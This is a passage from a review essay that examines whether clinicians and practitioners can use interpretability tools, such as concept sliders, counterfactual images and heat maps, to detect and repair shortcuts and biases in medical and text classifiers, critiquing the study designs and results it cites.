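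Abid and colleagues also tried it on medical classifiers. A skin-disease model was trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin and only 24 on dark skin. It misclassified 24 test images of the condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would help most. A pneumothorax model was trained only on X-rays taken from the front or back. It misclassified 150 X-rays taken from the side, and "lateral view" had the most negative score for all 150. The researchers already knew what the training data lacked. Their clinical concepts for the pneumothorax task did not include a chest drain, although the training X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health, the source of ChestX-ray14.

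A dermatologist and a cardiologist confirmed that the explanations made clinical sense. Checking an explanation this way is much easier than finding the fault, and a plausible explanation can be wrong. Abid and colleagues left studying how users respond to the scores to future work.

### Editing the picture

A tester can also change the network's input instead of the network itself. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists this and correcting a predicted concept as ways for people to intervene. As Abid and colleagues gradually turned a photograph of a green apple grey, the model's probability for "Granny Smith" fell and the counterfactual score for "greenness" rose, so the two tests agreed.

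Koh and colleagues edited a whole dataset by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They gave each of the 200 species its own type of background in training and a different type in testing. A standard network was wrong on 63% of the test images, and their bottleneck models were still wrong on 48% to 50%. The bottleneck models probably did better because many species share a concept such as "black wing", so each concept appeared against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues do not expect every list of concepts to protect a model this way.

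Editing the input tests the complete model, and it doesn't require access to the internal activations or depend on whether a feature is labelled accurately. However, it is hard to change only one thing. Turning an apple grey also removes the colour from everything around it. Erasing a drain from an X-ray requires filling in the anatomy behind it, and a poor repair could itself affect the classifier's score.

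Changing the input and changing the model's internal features have different weaknesses as tests, so a finding is more convincing if it survives both. In an example from Labarta and colleagues, adding the word "regular" to a photograph of a melanoma made a skin-lesion model misclassify it. The feature that contributed most to the error was one that responds to text, and suppressing that feature restored the correct answer.

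### Eight practitioners look for two faults

Labarta and colleagues also observed people running these tests. They interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers for about 40 minutes each. Seven of them had never used activation steering. The participants worked with SemanticLens, a web tool that ranks the features behind a prediction, shows images that strongly activate each feature, and provides a slider for changing the feature's strength. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software behind the tool and cites research showing that a system should respond within about a second to avoid interrupting the user's train of thought.

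The participants examined two faults in CLIP, a widely used model that classifies an image by finding the text label that fits it best. First, writing in an image can override what the image shows, so a banana with the wrong word on it gets the wrong label. Second, CLIP has a gender bias when recognising people's jobs. When a woman replaces a man in the picture, the prediction shifts towards a lower-status job, for instance from doctor to nurse. Participants saw two images for each fault, along with the correct labels.

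For each fault, participants first had only the ranked features and example images. They got the sliders once they had an idea about the cause or were stuck.

| Outcome | Text fault | Gender fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the feature responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

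(The paper's own table gives 1.3 for the last figure, but its rows average 1.5, which is also the number in the text.)

Everyone corrected both faults, but participants could correct a prediction without understanding why it was wrong. One corrected the text fault on the fourth attempt without having recognised the fault or found the feature behind it. Another corrected it by amplifying features for bananas and for cities until the model predicted "Banana" and "Berlin". Amplifying a banana feature would presumably push many images towards "Banana", so this correction is little evidence of why the model was wrong. Seven of the eight participants suppressed suspicious features at some point, which is a better test of whether a feature caused the error. The tool may have encouraged this by listing the features that contributed most to the wrong answer.

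Participants reasoned differently when they had the sliders. With only the rankings, they looked for features that seemed to go with the error, and two strongly trusted the explanations because they looked plausible. With the sliders, six stated a hypothesis about the cause before testing it, and six said they trusted the explanations because they had seen the model respond. One participant called a successful test "a proof for the hypothesis", while another described it as a correlation. A single test is better evidence than a correlation because the user changed only that feature by hand, but a test on one image hardly proves how the model behaves in general.

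It isn't clear how much the sliders contributed, because every participant got them after the rankings, when they had already had more practice with the tool and more time with the images. One participant guessed before steering that the model had used the text. The text fault also always came before the gender fault, which may be why the gender fault took fewer attempts. As Labarta and colleagues acknowledge, we can't separate these effects without a control group that spent the same time on the rankings alone.

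The faults were also easy to find. The text was visible in the image, and a person who compares a male and a female doctor can guess what might be wrong. One participant asked for a less obvious problem. The success rate was 100%, so the experiment could not have shown that one tool was better than another. It included no domain experts, and no sound model to test whether participants would raise false alarms. The study shows that practitioners can learn to run a causal test within minutes, but not whether a radiologist could use one to find a shortcut that nobody suspects.

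Expert users might also need clearer instructions. Only one of the eight practitioners understood that the slider multiplies a feature's activation. Several thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it fine-tuned the model. A physician with either misunderstanding might believe moving the slider had repaired the classifier, when it had changed only one prediction. Half the participants found the written descriptions of features confusing, but seven valued the example images.

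### Clinicians and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) tested whether people benefit from correcting concepts in a bottleneck model. They ran one study with 12 clinicians and another with 104 lay participants. Participants made decisions with a model's advice, and most could check that advice by inspecting or changing the model's concepts. They did not have to look for bugs.

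The clinicians were doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each examined ten photographs and decided which showed melanoma and which showed seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model gave its diagnosis and its values for 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and the clinicians could change any value with a slider. Half of them also saw heat maps. The model diagnosed seven of the ten photographs correctly.

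Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes on about a quarter of the cases. Only 14 of the changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally left the concept values at least as accurate as before, but they did not improve the model's diagnoses. Clinicians who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. With seven people in one group and five in the other, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Each clinician also chose whether to use the sliders, so the groups were self-selected.

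This result is disappointing compared with the simulated corrections by Koh and colleagues, in which a program supplied the recorded values and corrected concepts in an order that had worked well on other films. The clinicians had to decide for themselves which concepts were wrong and worth changing. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model gave the concepts different importance from what a clinician would, so a correct change often made no difference to the diagnosis. That mismatch could help someone find a bug. If a dermatologist corrects a sign that should be decisive and the diagnosis stays the same, they have reason to investigate what the model is using instead.

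Some evidence suggests that the sliders affected trust. In cases where clinicians didn't use the sliders, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 82% of the time, which was more often than the model was right. In cases where they did, they had agreed with its initial diagnosis only 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues think this suggests the sliders helped clinicians trust the model to the right degree. But clinicians may simply have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

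The lay participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and whether the player had an ace. Some players had a model trained on the deck used in the game, which chose the right move in 99% of test cases. Others had a model that Furby and colleagues had deliberately made less accurate by training it on a deck with different-looking aces and sevens. That model chose the right move in 81% of test cases. The table shows how often players made the best move.

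| What the player had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concept values | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| The same with sliders, which the player did not use | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| The same with sliders, which the player used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concept values improved play, but the effect was barely significant (one-sided p = 0.042). Using the sliders was associated with better play when the model was inaccurate and slightly worse play when it was accurate, with no significant difference overall. Players who used the sliders also agreed with the model more often afterwards, even when this did not improve their moves. Furby and colleagues warn that being able to experiment with a model may lead non-experts to trust it too much.

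Players could evidently recognise wrong concept values, which is more encouraging for debugging. As the games went on, they made fewer changes to concepts that the model had got right, but they kept correcting those it had got wrong, at about two changes per game. However, seeing that a model has misjudged a skin lesion takes specialist knowledge that counting cards on a table does not.

### What one successful test leaves open

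When a radiologist suppresses the drain feature on a film and the pneumothorax score collapses, the test may have changed more than the drain. Three of Labarta and colleagues' participants raised this concern. For example, suppose the drain and the pleural line correspond to directions of length 1 inside the network, with a dot product of 0.4. Reducing the drain from 2 to 0 subtracts two units of its direction. If later layers measure the pleural line by projecting onto its direction, that measurement also falls, by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With the weights from the earlier example, the logit drops by 2.4 because of the drain and by another 0.72 because of the pleural line. Attributing the whole drop to the drain would overstate its effect by 30%.

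A sensible precaution is to repeat the test on features that should not matter. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* strengthened the concepts present in each image, then, as a control, made the same number of changes with the concept names shuffled. It found that the benefit depended on matching each name to the right part of the model. For the drain, the equivalent would be to suppress other features that are equally active on the same film. If the score falls just as far, the effect is not specific to the drain.

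A test that produces no change is harder to interpret. The model may not use drains, or the feature may be a poor way to control how it uses them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested 12,000 features from one layer of CLIP and found that only 1,322, or 11%, could steer the model's output to the degree they required. In a related test, the features gave control over only about 550 of 5,000 concepts. The model may also have divided the concept among several features, so that suppressing one leaves the others active. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model doesn't rely on drains just because one feature failed to change the score.

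Steering can also go wrong because the autoencoder only approximates the network. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that changing features can harm predictions when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations poorly. Poor reconstruction is most likely on images unlike the autoencoder's training images, which may be the ones an auditor is curious about.

Three of the eight practitioners pointed out that correcting one prediction doesn't show that the same change would work elsewhere, and one wanted results on a full test set before trusting the method. Another participant proposed that the tool show a global score next to each local correction, so that users could see how the change affected the model's other predictions. In the invented example, suppressing the drain lowered the probability by 0.48 on film A, 0.15 on film C and not at all on film B. Because no single film is enough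 to describe the model, a radiologist would want to know the average change over many drained films, how much it varies, and how often it reverses the diagnosis. Undrained films need a separate test that adds the drain, because suppressing it can't reveal anything about them.

Even a full test set comes from a particular source. Yin applied a star classifier trained on data from the Gaia space telescope to stars from OGLE, a ground-based survey. Its accuracy fell to 17.5%, about what random guessing among six classes would give. The concept values showed which quantities differed most between the surveys. But replacing those values did not restore the accuracy, and neither did replacing all twelve concepts with typical values for each star's true class. Accuracy recovered partly, to 53.3%, only after further training on OGLE data.

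## Do physicians notice when a model is flawed?

When researchers gave physicians many altered images to compare, the physicians identified questionable cues that real classifiers used. But when physicians diagnose patients with help from a flawed model, they often follow its advice, and explanations have done little to stop them.

These results concern two different tasks. Overruling a model means rejecting its answer for one patient. Discovering a bug means recognising a fault that recurs across patients, such as a reliance on chest drains. A radiologist who sees a collapsed lung on an X-ray can overrule a model that missed it without knowing what caused the error. To discover that the model relies on drains, the radiologist has to notice what the missed cases have in common, or test the model directly.

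### Two dermatologists examine five classifiers

The best evidence on whether physicians discover flaws comes from dermatology. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. (A journal later published the paper as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).) None of the classifiers had a planted bug. Two came from public smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one imitated the winner of a competition.

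The method relies on counterfactual images, which are pictures altered to change the classifier's output. For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model (a network that produces images) to redraw photographs of skin. Each new picture had to look real, get a chosen score from the classifier, and stay close enough to the original that the generative model could turn it back. From each photograph they made two versions, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. If the malignant version has a darker mole and pinker skin, those changes presumably raised the score.

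That inference fails if the generative model also changes things the classifier ignores. An earlier version of the method had this flaw because it rewarded pictures for resembling real photographs with the same classifier score, even in features that did not affect the score. DeGrave and colleagues instead rewarded resemblance to any real photograph, and tested the change with a red dot. They trained a classifier on photographs without the dot, then added the dot to every melanoma in the generative model's training images. The earlier version altered the dot, which would have wrongly suggested that the classifier used it, while the revised version left the dot unchanged.

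Two dermatologists with six years' experience each, apparently both members of the research team, then examined the pairs. After they had screened out pictures with visible flaws, 192 photographs remained, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The dermatologists worked independently and saw the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which picture the classifier had labeled malignant. For each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they could see. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a menu for the rest. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take one person about 24 hours.

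The researchers then counted the answers. Suppose the two dermatologists give 200 answers about 100 pairs from one classifier, noting pinker skin in the benign picture in 60 answers and in the malignant picture in 20. Since the first share (0.30) is more than twice the second (0.10), the researchers would conclude that pinkness mainly pushes this classifier towards "benign".

| What differed | Effect on the classifiers | Is it legitimate evidence? |
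|---|---|---|
| Darker growth | Almost always towards "malignant" | Yes, dermatologists use it too |
| More colours in the growth | Usually towards "malignant" | Yes |
| Irregular network of pigment | Towards "malignant" in three classifiers | Yes |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | Debatable, since they may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards "benign" in magnified images, sometimes the reverse in ordinary photographs | Debatable, since it may show where on the body the growth is |
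| Pinker picture overall | Depended on the classifier | Almost certainly not, since it reflects lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards "malignant" | No, whether it reflects skin tone or lighting |

A co-author suggested to Stanford HAI (*Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs*, 2024) that one training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair sometimes pushed a classifier towards "malignant", but not why it more often had the opposite effect.

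DeGrave and colleagues also tried three kinds of heat map on one of the classifiers, but learned only that it might be focusing on the growth.

As evidence that these are genuine bugs, the researchers confirmed that the classifiers rely on colour. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images and found that pinker versions got more benign scores from one classifier and more malignant scores from another, as the dermatologists' answers had indicated. The largest effect was a drop of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could not check most of the other cues this way because they could not reliably change a feature such as a pigment network without changing anything else.

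The evidence that the cues cause important errors is weaker. In one example, an app's classifier called a harmless growth a melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. But the colour test measured changes in the scores, not in accuracy. The finding about darker skin is potentially the most serious, but the researchers could not tell whether the darkness came from patients' skin tone or the lighting. They argue that both are worrying because cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly.

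This is still stronger evidence of discovery than the example of the clinician who named chest drains as a likely shortcut, because that shortcut was already in the literature. DeGrave and colleagues describe several of their cues as previously unreported, and they did not give the dermatologists a fixed list to choose from.

However, we can't calculate what share of the flaws the dermatologists found, because nobody knows all the flaws in these classifiers. The dermatologists could record only what they could see and describe, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out patterns peculiar to AI. A faint change that strongly affects the score might be missing from the counts. The red-dot test checked for false alarms from the generative model, but there was no flawless classifier to show how often the whole procedure raises them.

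The dermatologists also did only part of the debugging. They did not know which classifier they were examining, so they could not form a hypothesis about it. They described differences, and the researchers used counts to turn those descriptions into findings. The study therefore supports giving experts a well-defined role in a larger audit, but it doesn't show what a physician could find alone with a tool. Few hospitals could easily repeat the study, since each of the ten generative models took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

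The classifier that agreed most with the dermatologists about which picture in a pair looked malignant was not the most accurate of the five. This side result is a reason not to judge a classifier by whether experts agree with it.

Other researchers have since developed new ways to make counterfactual images. For example, *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* presents a tool for auditing classifiers that read cancer slides. Better images alone do not show that experts can use them to find bugs. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) asked experts whether altered images of the eye looked real and showed meaningful signs of disease, but not whether the classifier used to make the images was flawed.

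### Clinicians given a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians who use a model to diagnose one patient at a time. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

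Participants first assessed two patients without AI. They then assessed six more, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw image-based explanations. According to The Hospitalist, a ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The accuracies in the table are the participants' 73.0% accuracy without AI plus the changes that Jabbour and colleagues report.

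| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points compared with working without a model. Explanations recovered about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

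Explanations also raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model. If they had exposed the bias, they should have helped far more with the biased model, but they did not.

These explanations contained a clue to the flaw, unlike some of the heat maps in earlier experiments. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model diagnosed pneumonia based on signs of age in the X-ray, such as bone density. The explanation highlighted areas outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

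A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to infer that the model treats old age as evidence of pneumonia. They might reasonably dismiss the highlight as noise instead, especially if the model's other predictions are sensible.

The study was large and randomly assigned whether participants saw explanations, so it is strong evidence about whether explanations help clinicians overrule biased predictions. It is much weaker evidence about whether they help clinicians discover that a model is biased, because the researchers asked participants to diagnose patients, not to assess the model, and showed each of them only three biased predictions. A clinician who began to suspect a pattern had almost no further cases to check.

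Most of the participants were also not specialists in reading X-rays, and radiologists might do better. However, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, cites an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, alone or combined with numerical information, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. The experimenters designed these explanations by hand, so the result can't be due to a particular explanation algorithm.

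### Doctors given faulty explanations

The Jabbour experiment used flawed predictions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead corrupted the explanations and left the model's advice unchanged. The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients, so it predicts a quantity rather than a class, but the question about physicians is much the same.

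Eight clinicians first chose doses for 40 patients in three rounds, at least a week apart. They chose without AI, then with the model's recommendation, and then with both the recommendation and a genuine explanation. The error is the average difference between their doses and those a panel of specialists recommended.

| Help from the model | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
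|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The error was significantly lower with the full system than with no help, but adding the explanation to the recommended dose did not significantly change it. Since the explanation always came last, some of the improvement may have come from practice with the same patients.

For ten cases, He and colleagues secretly made the explanations nonsensical by shuffling the list of factors. The effect of yesterday's insulin dose, for example, might appear beside the patient's age. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations resembled a rare but plausible case. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and the four junior clinicians were especially likely to do worse.

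He and colleagues conclude that poor explanations can do harm, but the clinicians may still have noticed that the explanations were nonsense. The benefit score combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who recognised that an explanation was absurd and became less confident could therefore get a lower score, even though doubt would be sensible and perhaps a first step towards discovering the flaw. To find out whether clinicians noticed, a study would have to ask them whether anything seemed wrong. The result is tentative in any case, because the study had eight clinicians and ten cases.

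The same system illustrates a less obvious risk in asking experts to improve explanations. The method fits a simple set of contributions to the dosing model's behaviour, one for each factor and each pair of factors. He and colleagues added medical rules from guidelines and a panel of three experts, so the program chooses the contributions that minimise

(mismatch with the dosing model) + λ₁ × (violation of rule 1) + λ₂ × (violation of rule 2) + …

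A larger λ makes the program follow that rule more strictly, even if this means fitting the dosing model less closely.

In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin fell from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. It raised the dose in the revised explanation.

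He and colleagues treat this as a correction, which it is if the original explanation misrepresented the dosing model. But the rules changed only the explanation, so if the model really did respond in the wrong direction, the original explanation showed a bug and the revision hid it.

Experts rated 74.3% of the items in the final explanations as fully correct, compared with 52.5% in the original ones. They judged the items against medical knowledge, so the final explanations may not describe the model any better. An explanation that surprises an expert can be the most useful kind for debugging.

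### What explanations add to diagnosis

Most medical studies of AI explanations measure how well clinicians diagnose patients. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that explains its predictions in dermatologists' own terms. Among 116 participants, these explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with the AI's predictions alone, but they did increase confidence and trust.

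Chanda and colleagues designed the system partly to avoid a problem with heat maps. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, the dermatologist will tend to assume the model used that feature, even if it used something else in the same area, such as a ruler. Expertise may make this worse, because someone who knows many signs of melanoma can more easily find one in whatever area the map highlights.

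A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a small gain in accuracy. In the study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with AI predictions, then the same images with predictions and explanations. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is about half an image more diagnosed correctly per person if the images were evenly split between the two. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

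The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but some of it may have come from seeing the images a second time. Everyone had already seen the images before the phase with explanations, and no comparison group saw them twice without explanations.

The broader evidence is similar. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image models. Thirty-three of these studies (65%) included ten or fewer clinicians. They rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

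| Participants | What they received | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 118 medical non-experts | Counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heat map | Counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction |
| 97 clinicians | Heat maps, in a survey | High ratings for understanding and trust |
| 46 clinicians | Concept-based explanations of pregnancy ultrasound scans | One kind was useful in 72.4% of cases |
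| 45 emergency physicians | Predictions with heat maps during real work | They did not change their diagnoses |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Predictions for brain scans, then heat maps as well | 87.7% accuracy with predictions, 88.5% with heat maps too, not a significant gain |
| 31 clinical geneticists | Explanations of a tool that analyses faces | High satisfaction |
| 28 clinicians | Increasingly detailed explanations of breast-cancer predictions | More detail reduced understanding and accuracy |
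| 27 ophthalmologists | Six kinds of output | They often overestimated how well they understood them |

Clinicians evidently like explanations more than they benefit from them. Among the neurosurgeons, 31% of the changes of mind that explanations prompted were wrong.

The largest study in the table should not count as evidence about clinicians. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) developed the counterfactual images in *GANterfactual* for people without medical expertise, and Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that the 118 participants were not experts. Yet the review appears to include them in its total of 861 clinicians. It also uses this study as its strongest evidence that counterfactuals and other examples work better than heat maps. That may be true for clinicians, but the evidence from clinicians comes from much smaller studies.

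Only 11 of the 51 studies considered whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and six tested it explicitly. Two of the six found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time on cases chosen because the model was wrong.

### Why better diagnosis does not show that anyone found a bug

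Suppose a model misreads 20 of 100 chest X-rays. Five of the errors are collapsed lungs that it misses because it relies on chest drains to detect them, and these patients have no drains. The other 15 errors are unrelated to each other. Radiologists who see only the predictions correct 8 of the 15 unrelated errors and none of the five missed collapsed lungs. Radiologists who also see explanations correct 12 of the 15 and none of the five. If both groups accept all the correct predictions, the explanations raise accuracy from 88% to 92%, but the model's reliance on drains still harms the same patients.

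An explanation can also improve a diagnosis without helping the physician notice a fault in the model. For example, a heat map might draw attention to a small tumour that the physician had overlooked. An explanation used this way helps most when the model is right.

Conversely, a radiologist may discover an important flaw during an audit, such as the model's reliance on drains, but diagnoses won't improve until someone repairs the model or changes how the hospital uses it. Until then, a study that measured only diagnostic accuracy would record no benefit.

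Studies therefore need to measure separately whether physicians discover flaws. An experimenter could plant a shortcut in some models, let physicians examine many cases from each, and ask them to name any systematic fault. Going by Ud Din and colleagues' descriptions, none of the eight low-risk studies did this. Yet debugging is a recognised purpose of explanations in medicine. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* has separate items for identifying bias and for troubleshooting a model.

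### A defence of post-hoc explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, by the philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), argues that critics have been too harsh on explanations that a separate method produces for a model too complicated to understand directly. Heat maps and LIME are examples. Critics object that these explanations only approximate what the model does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely accurate explanation would be identical to the model, which would make the model unnecessary.

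Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and we rely on them anyway. Scientists likewise learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues claim that post-hoc explanations can help users predict how a model will behave, make clinicians who work with AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

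They accept that such explanations may not reliably detect spurious correlations, citing 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, but argue that explanations can still help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Their main evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw heat maps as well as predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw predictions alone. Those shown heat maps were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

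The case for explanations therefore depends mainly on whether they help experts overrule a model's mistakes, not on whether they help experts discover its flaws, and the evidence on overruling is mixed. The Senoner result supports the modest claim that explanations sometimes help. But in the much larger experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not significantly help clinicians resist a biased model, and heat maps barely helped the neurosurgeons. In the computer comparison by Chapagai and colleagues, the classifier's own confidence predicted errors almost as well alone as it did when combined with the location of the highlighting.

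The task may explain some of the difference. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot for a lesion, but when a model infers pneumonia from signs of old age, there may be nothing at the highlighted spot to check. If this is right, heat maps help more with ordinary mistakes than with shortcuts, which would be consistent with both results.

Hatherley and colleagues also suggest ways to make people less likely to accept whatever a model proposes, such as requiring clinicians to decide before they see its answer, or showing several possible explanations. The review by Ud Din and colleagues gives this some support, because the two studies with positive safety results both used designs of this kind. One showed arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. But the studies had only 10 and 16 clinicians, and they too tested decisions about individual patients.

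Post-hoc explanations may be more useful for discovering flaws than the defence implies. The counterfactual images that DeGrave and colleagues used are also post-hoc explanations, and they helped dermatologists identify cues that heat maps had not revealed. The 2022 experiments tested only heat maps, concept scores and influential training images, so they do not show that every post-hoc method fails.

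The comparison with human reasons is less convincing for debugging than for justifying a decision. A physician can justify a dose with good medical reasons even if the model recommended it for other reasons, but someone looking for a bug needs to know the model's actual reasons, including the bad ones. DeGrave and colleagues addressed this by checking that their method would not alter a red dot the classifier ignored. The medical rules in the insulin system, however, could make a faulty model's explanation look sound.

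## Does acting on an expert's finding repair the model?

Acting on a correct finding can improve a classifier a lot, but usually only after retraining. Switching off the parts of the model that respond to a shortcut is often not enough, and a model retrained on the same data can learn a new shortcut. There is little evidence about repairs based on what domain experts find, apart from the case of the clinician whose warning about chest drains guided a coding agent. In the experiments below, the feedback came from crowdworkers, computer science students, language models or the researchers themselves.

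### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

Unlike moving a slider, which temporarily changes one prediction, a repair permanently changes the model, so it is a further test of the diagnosis. If a pneumothorax classifier misses collapsed lungs that have no chest drain because it relies on drains, ending that reliance should raise its accuracy on those cases, which are its worst group. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set may fall a little, since drains do help it predict pneumothorax there.

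This prediction can fail even if the diagnosis is right. In the invented classifier from earlier, film B shows a collapsed lung without a drain. Switching off the drain feature leaves the model's probability of a collapsed lung at 0.45, so the model still misses it. The patient benefits only if retraining increases the weight on the pleural line. If that weight rises from 0.9 to 1.5, the probability becomes 0.73.

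A model that improves after retraining with an expert's feedback may have improved because of the extra training rather than the feedback. A fair test therefore needs a comparison model that gets the same retraining without the feedback.

### Early methods

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people switch off features in small neural networks that classify text. Each network had 30 features in its last hidden layer. For each feature, crowdworkers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most and chose the class the phrases suggested, or said the phrases could suggest either class. If the majority did not pick the class that the network used the feature for, the researchers switched the feature off and then retrained the final layer.

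One task was to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. Earlier work with LIME had shown that a classifier for this task relied on words such as "Posting". The new networks had learned to treat people's names as signs of atheism. After about 14 of the 30 features were switched off based on the crowdworkers' answers, the F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on messages from the original source but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subject. This pattern would be expected after removing a shortcut.

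The results for gender bias were mixed. In networks that classified biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, the crowdworkers' choices reduced the gender gap in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163 and the gap in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. In networks that detected abusive language, their choices made the bias worse. Many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive and also mention women, so the crowdworkers reasonably kept them. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most of the bias but lowered F1 on the main dataset by four points. When a feature mixes evidence with a shortcut, a person who can only keep or discard whole features must either leave the shortcut in or lose the evidence.

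Another early approach changes what the model is trained to do. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a 2017 method called Right for the Right Reasons, in which someone marks the irrelevant regions of each input. Training then minimises, in outline,

(prediction error) + λ × (size of the attributions in the marked regions)

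A larger λ penalizes the model more heavily for relying on those regions. A heavy penalty would suit a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray better than a chest drain, because the drain's tube lies across the lung the model is supposed to use.

A newer method, RR-ClArC, penalises reliance on a concept instead of a region. It adds λ(∇h·v)² to the prediction error, where v is the shortcut's concept activation vector and ∇h·v is the directional derivative that TCAV uses to measure sensitivity. If v also captures signs of disease, the model will learn to ignore those as well.

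### Switching off gender in a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied the idea behind FIND to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are more likely to represent one concept each. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well using gender or profession. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps.

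1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with a large effect. There were 67.
2. Read the texts that most activate each feature, and the words whose probability changes most without it.
3. Switch off the features that have nothing to do with the task.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies.

The researchers themselves judged the features and switched off 55 of the 67. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

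| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
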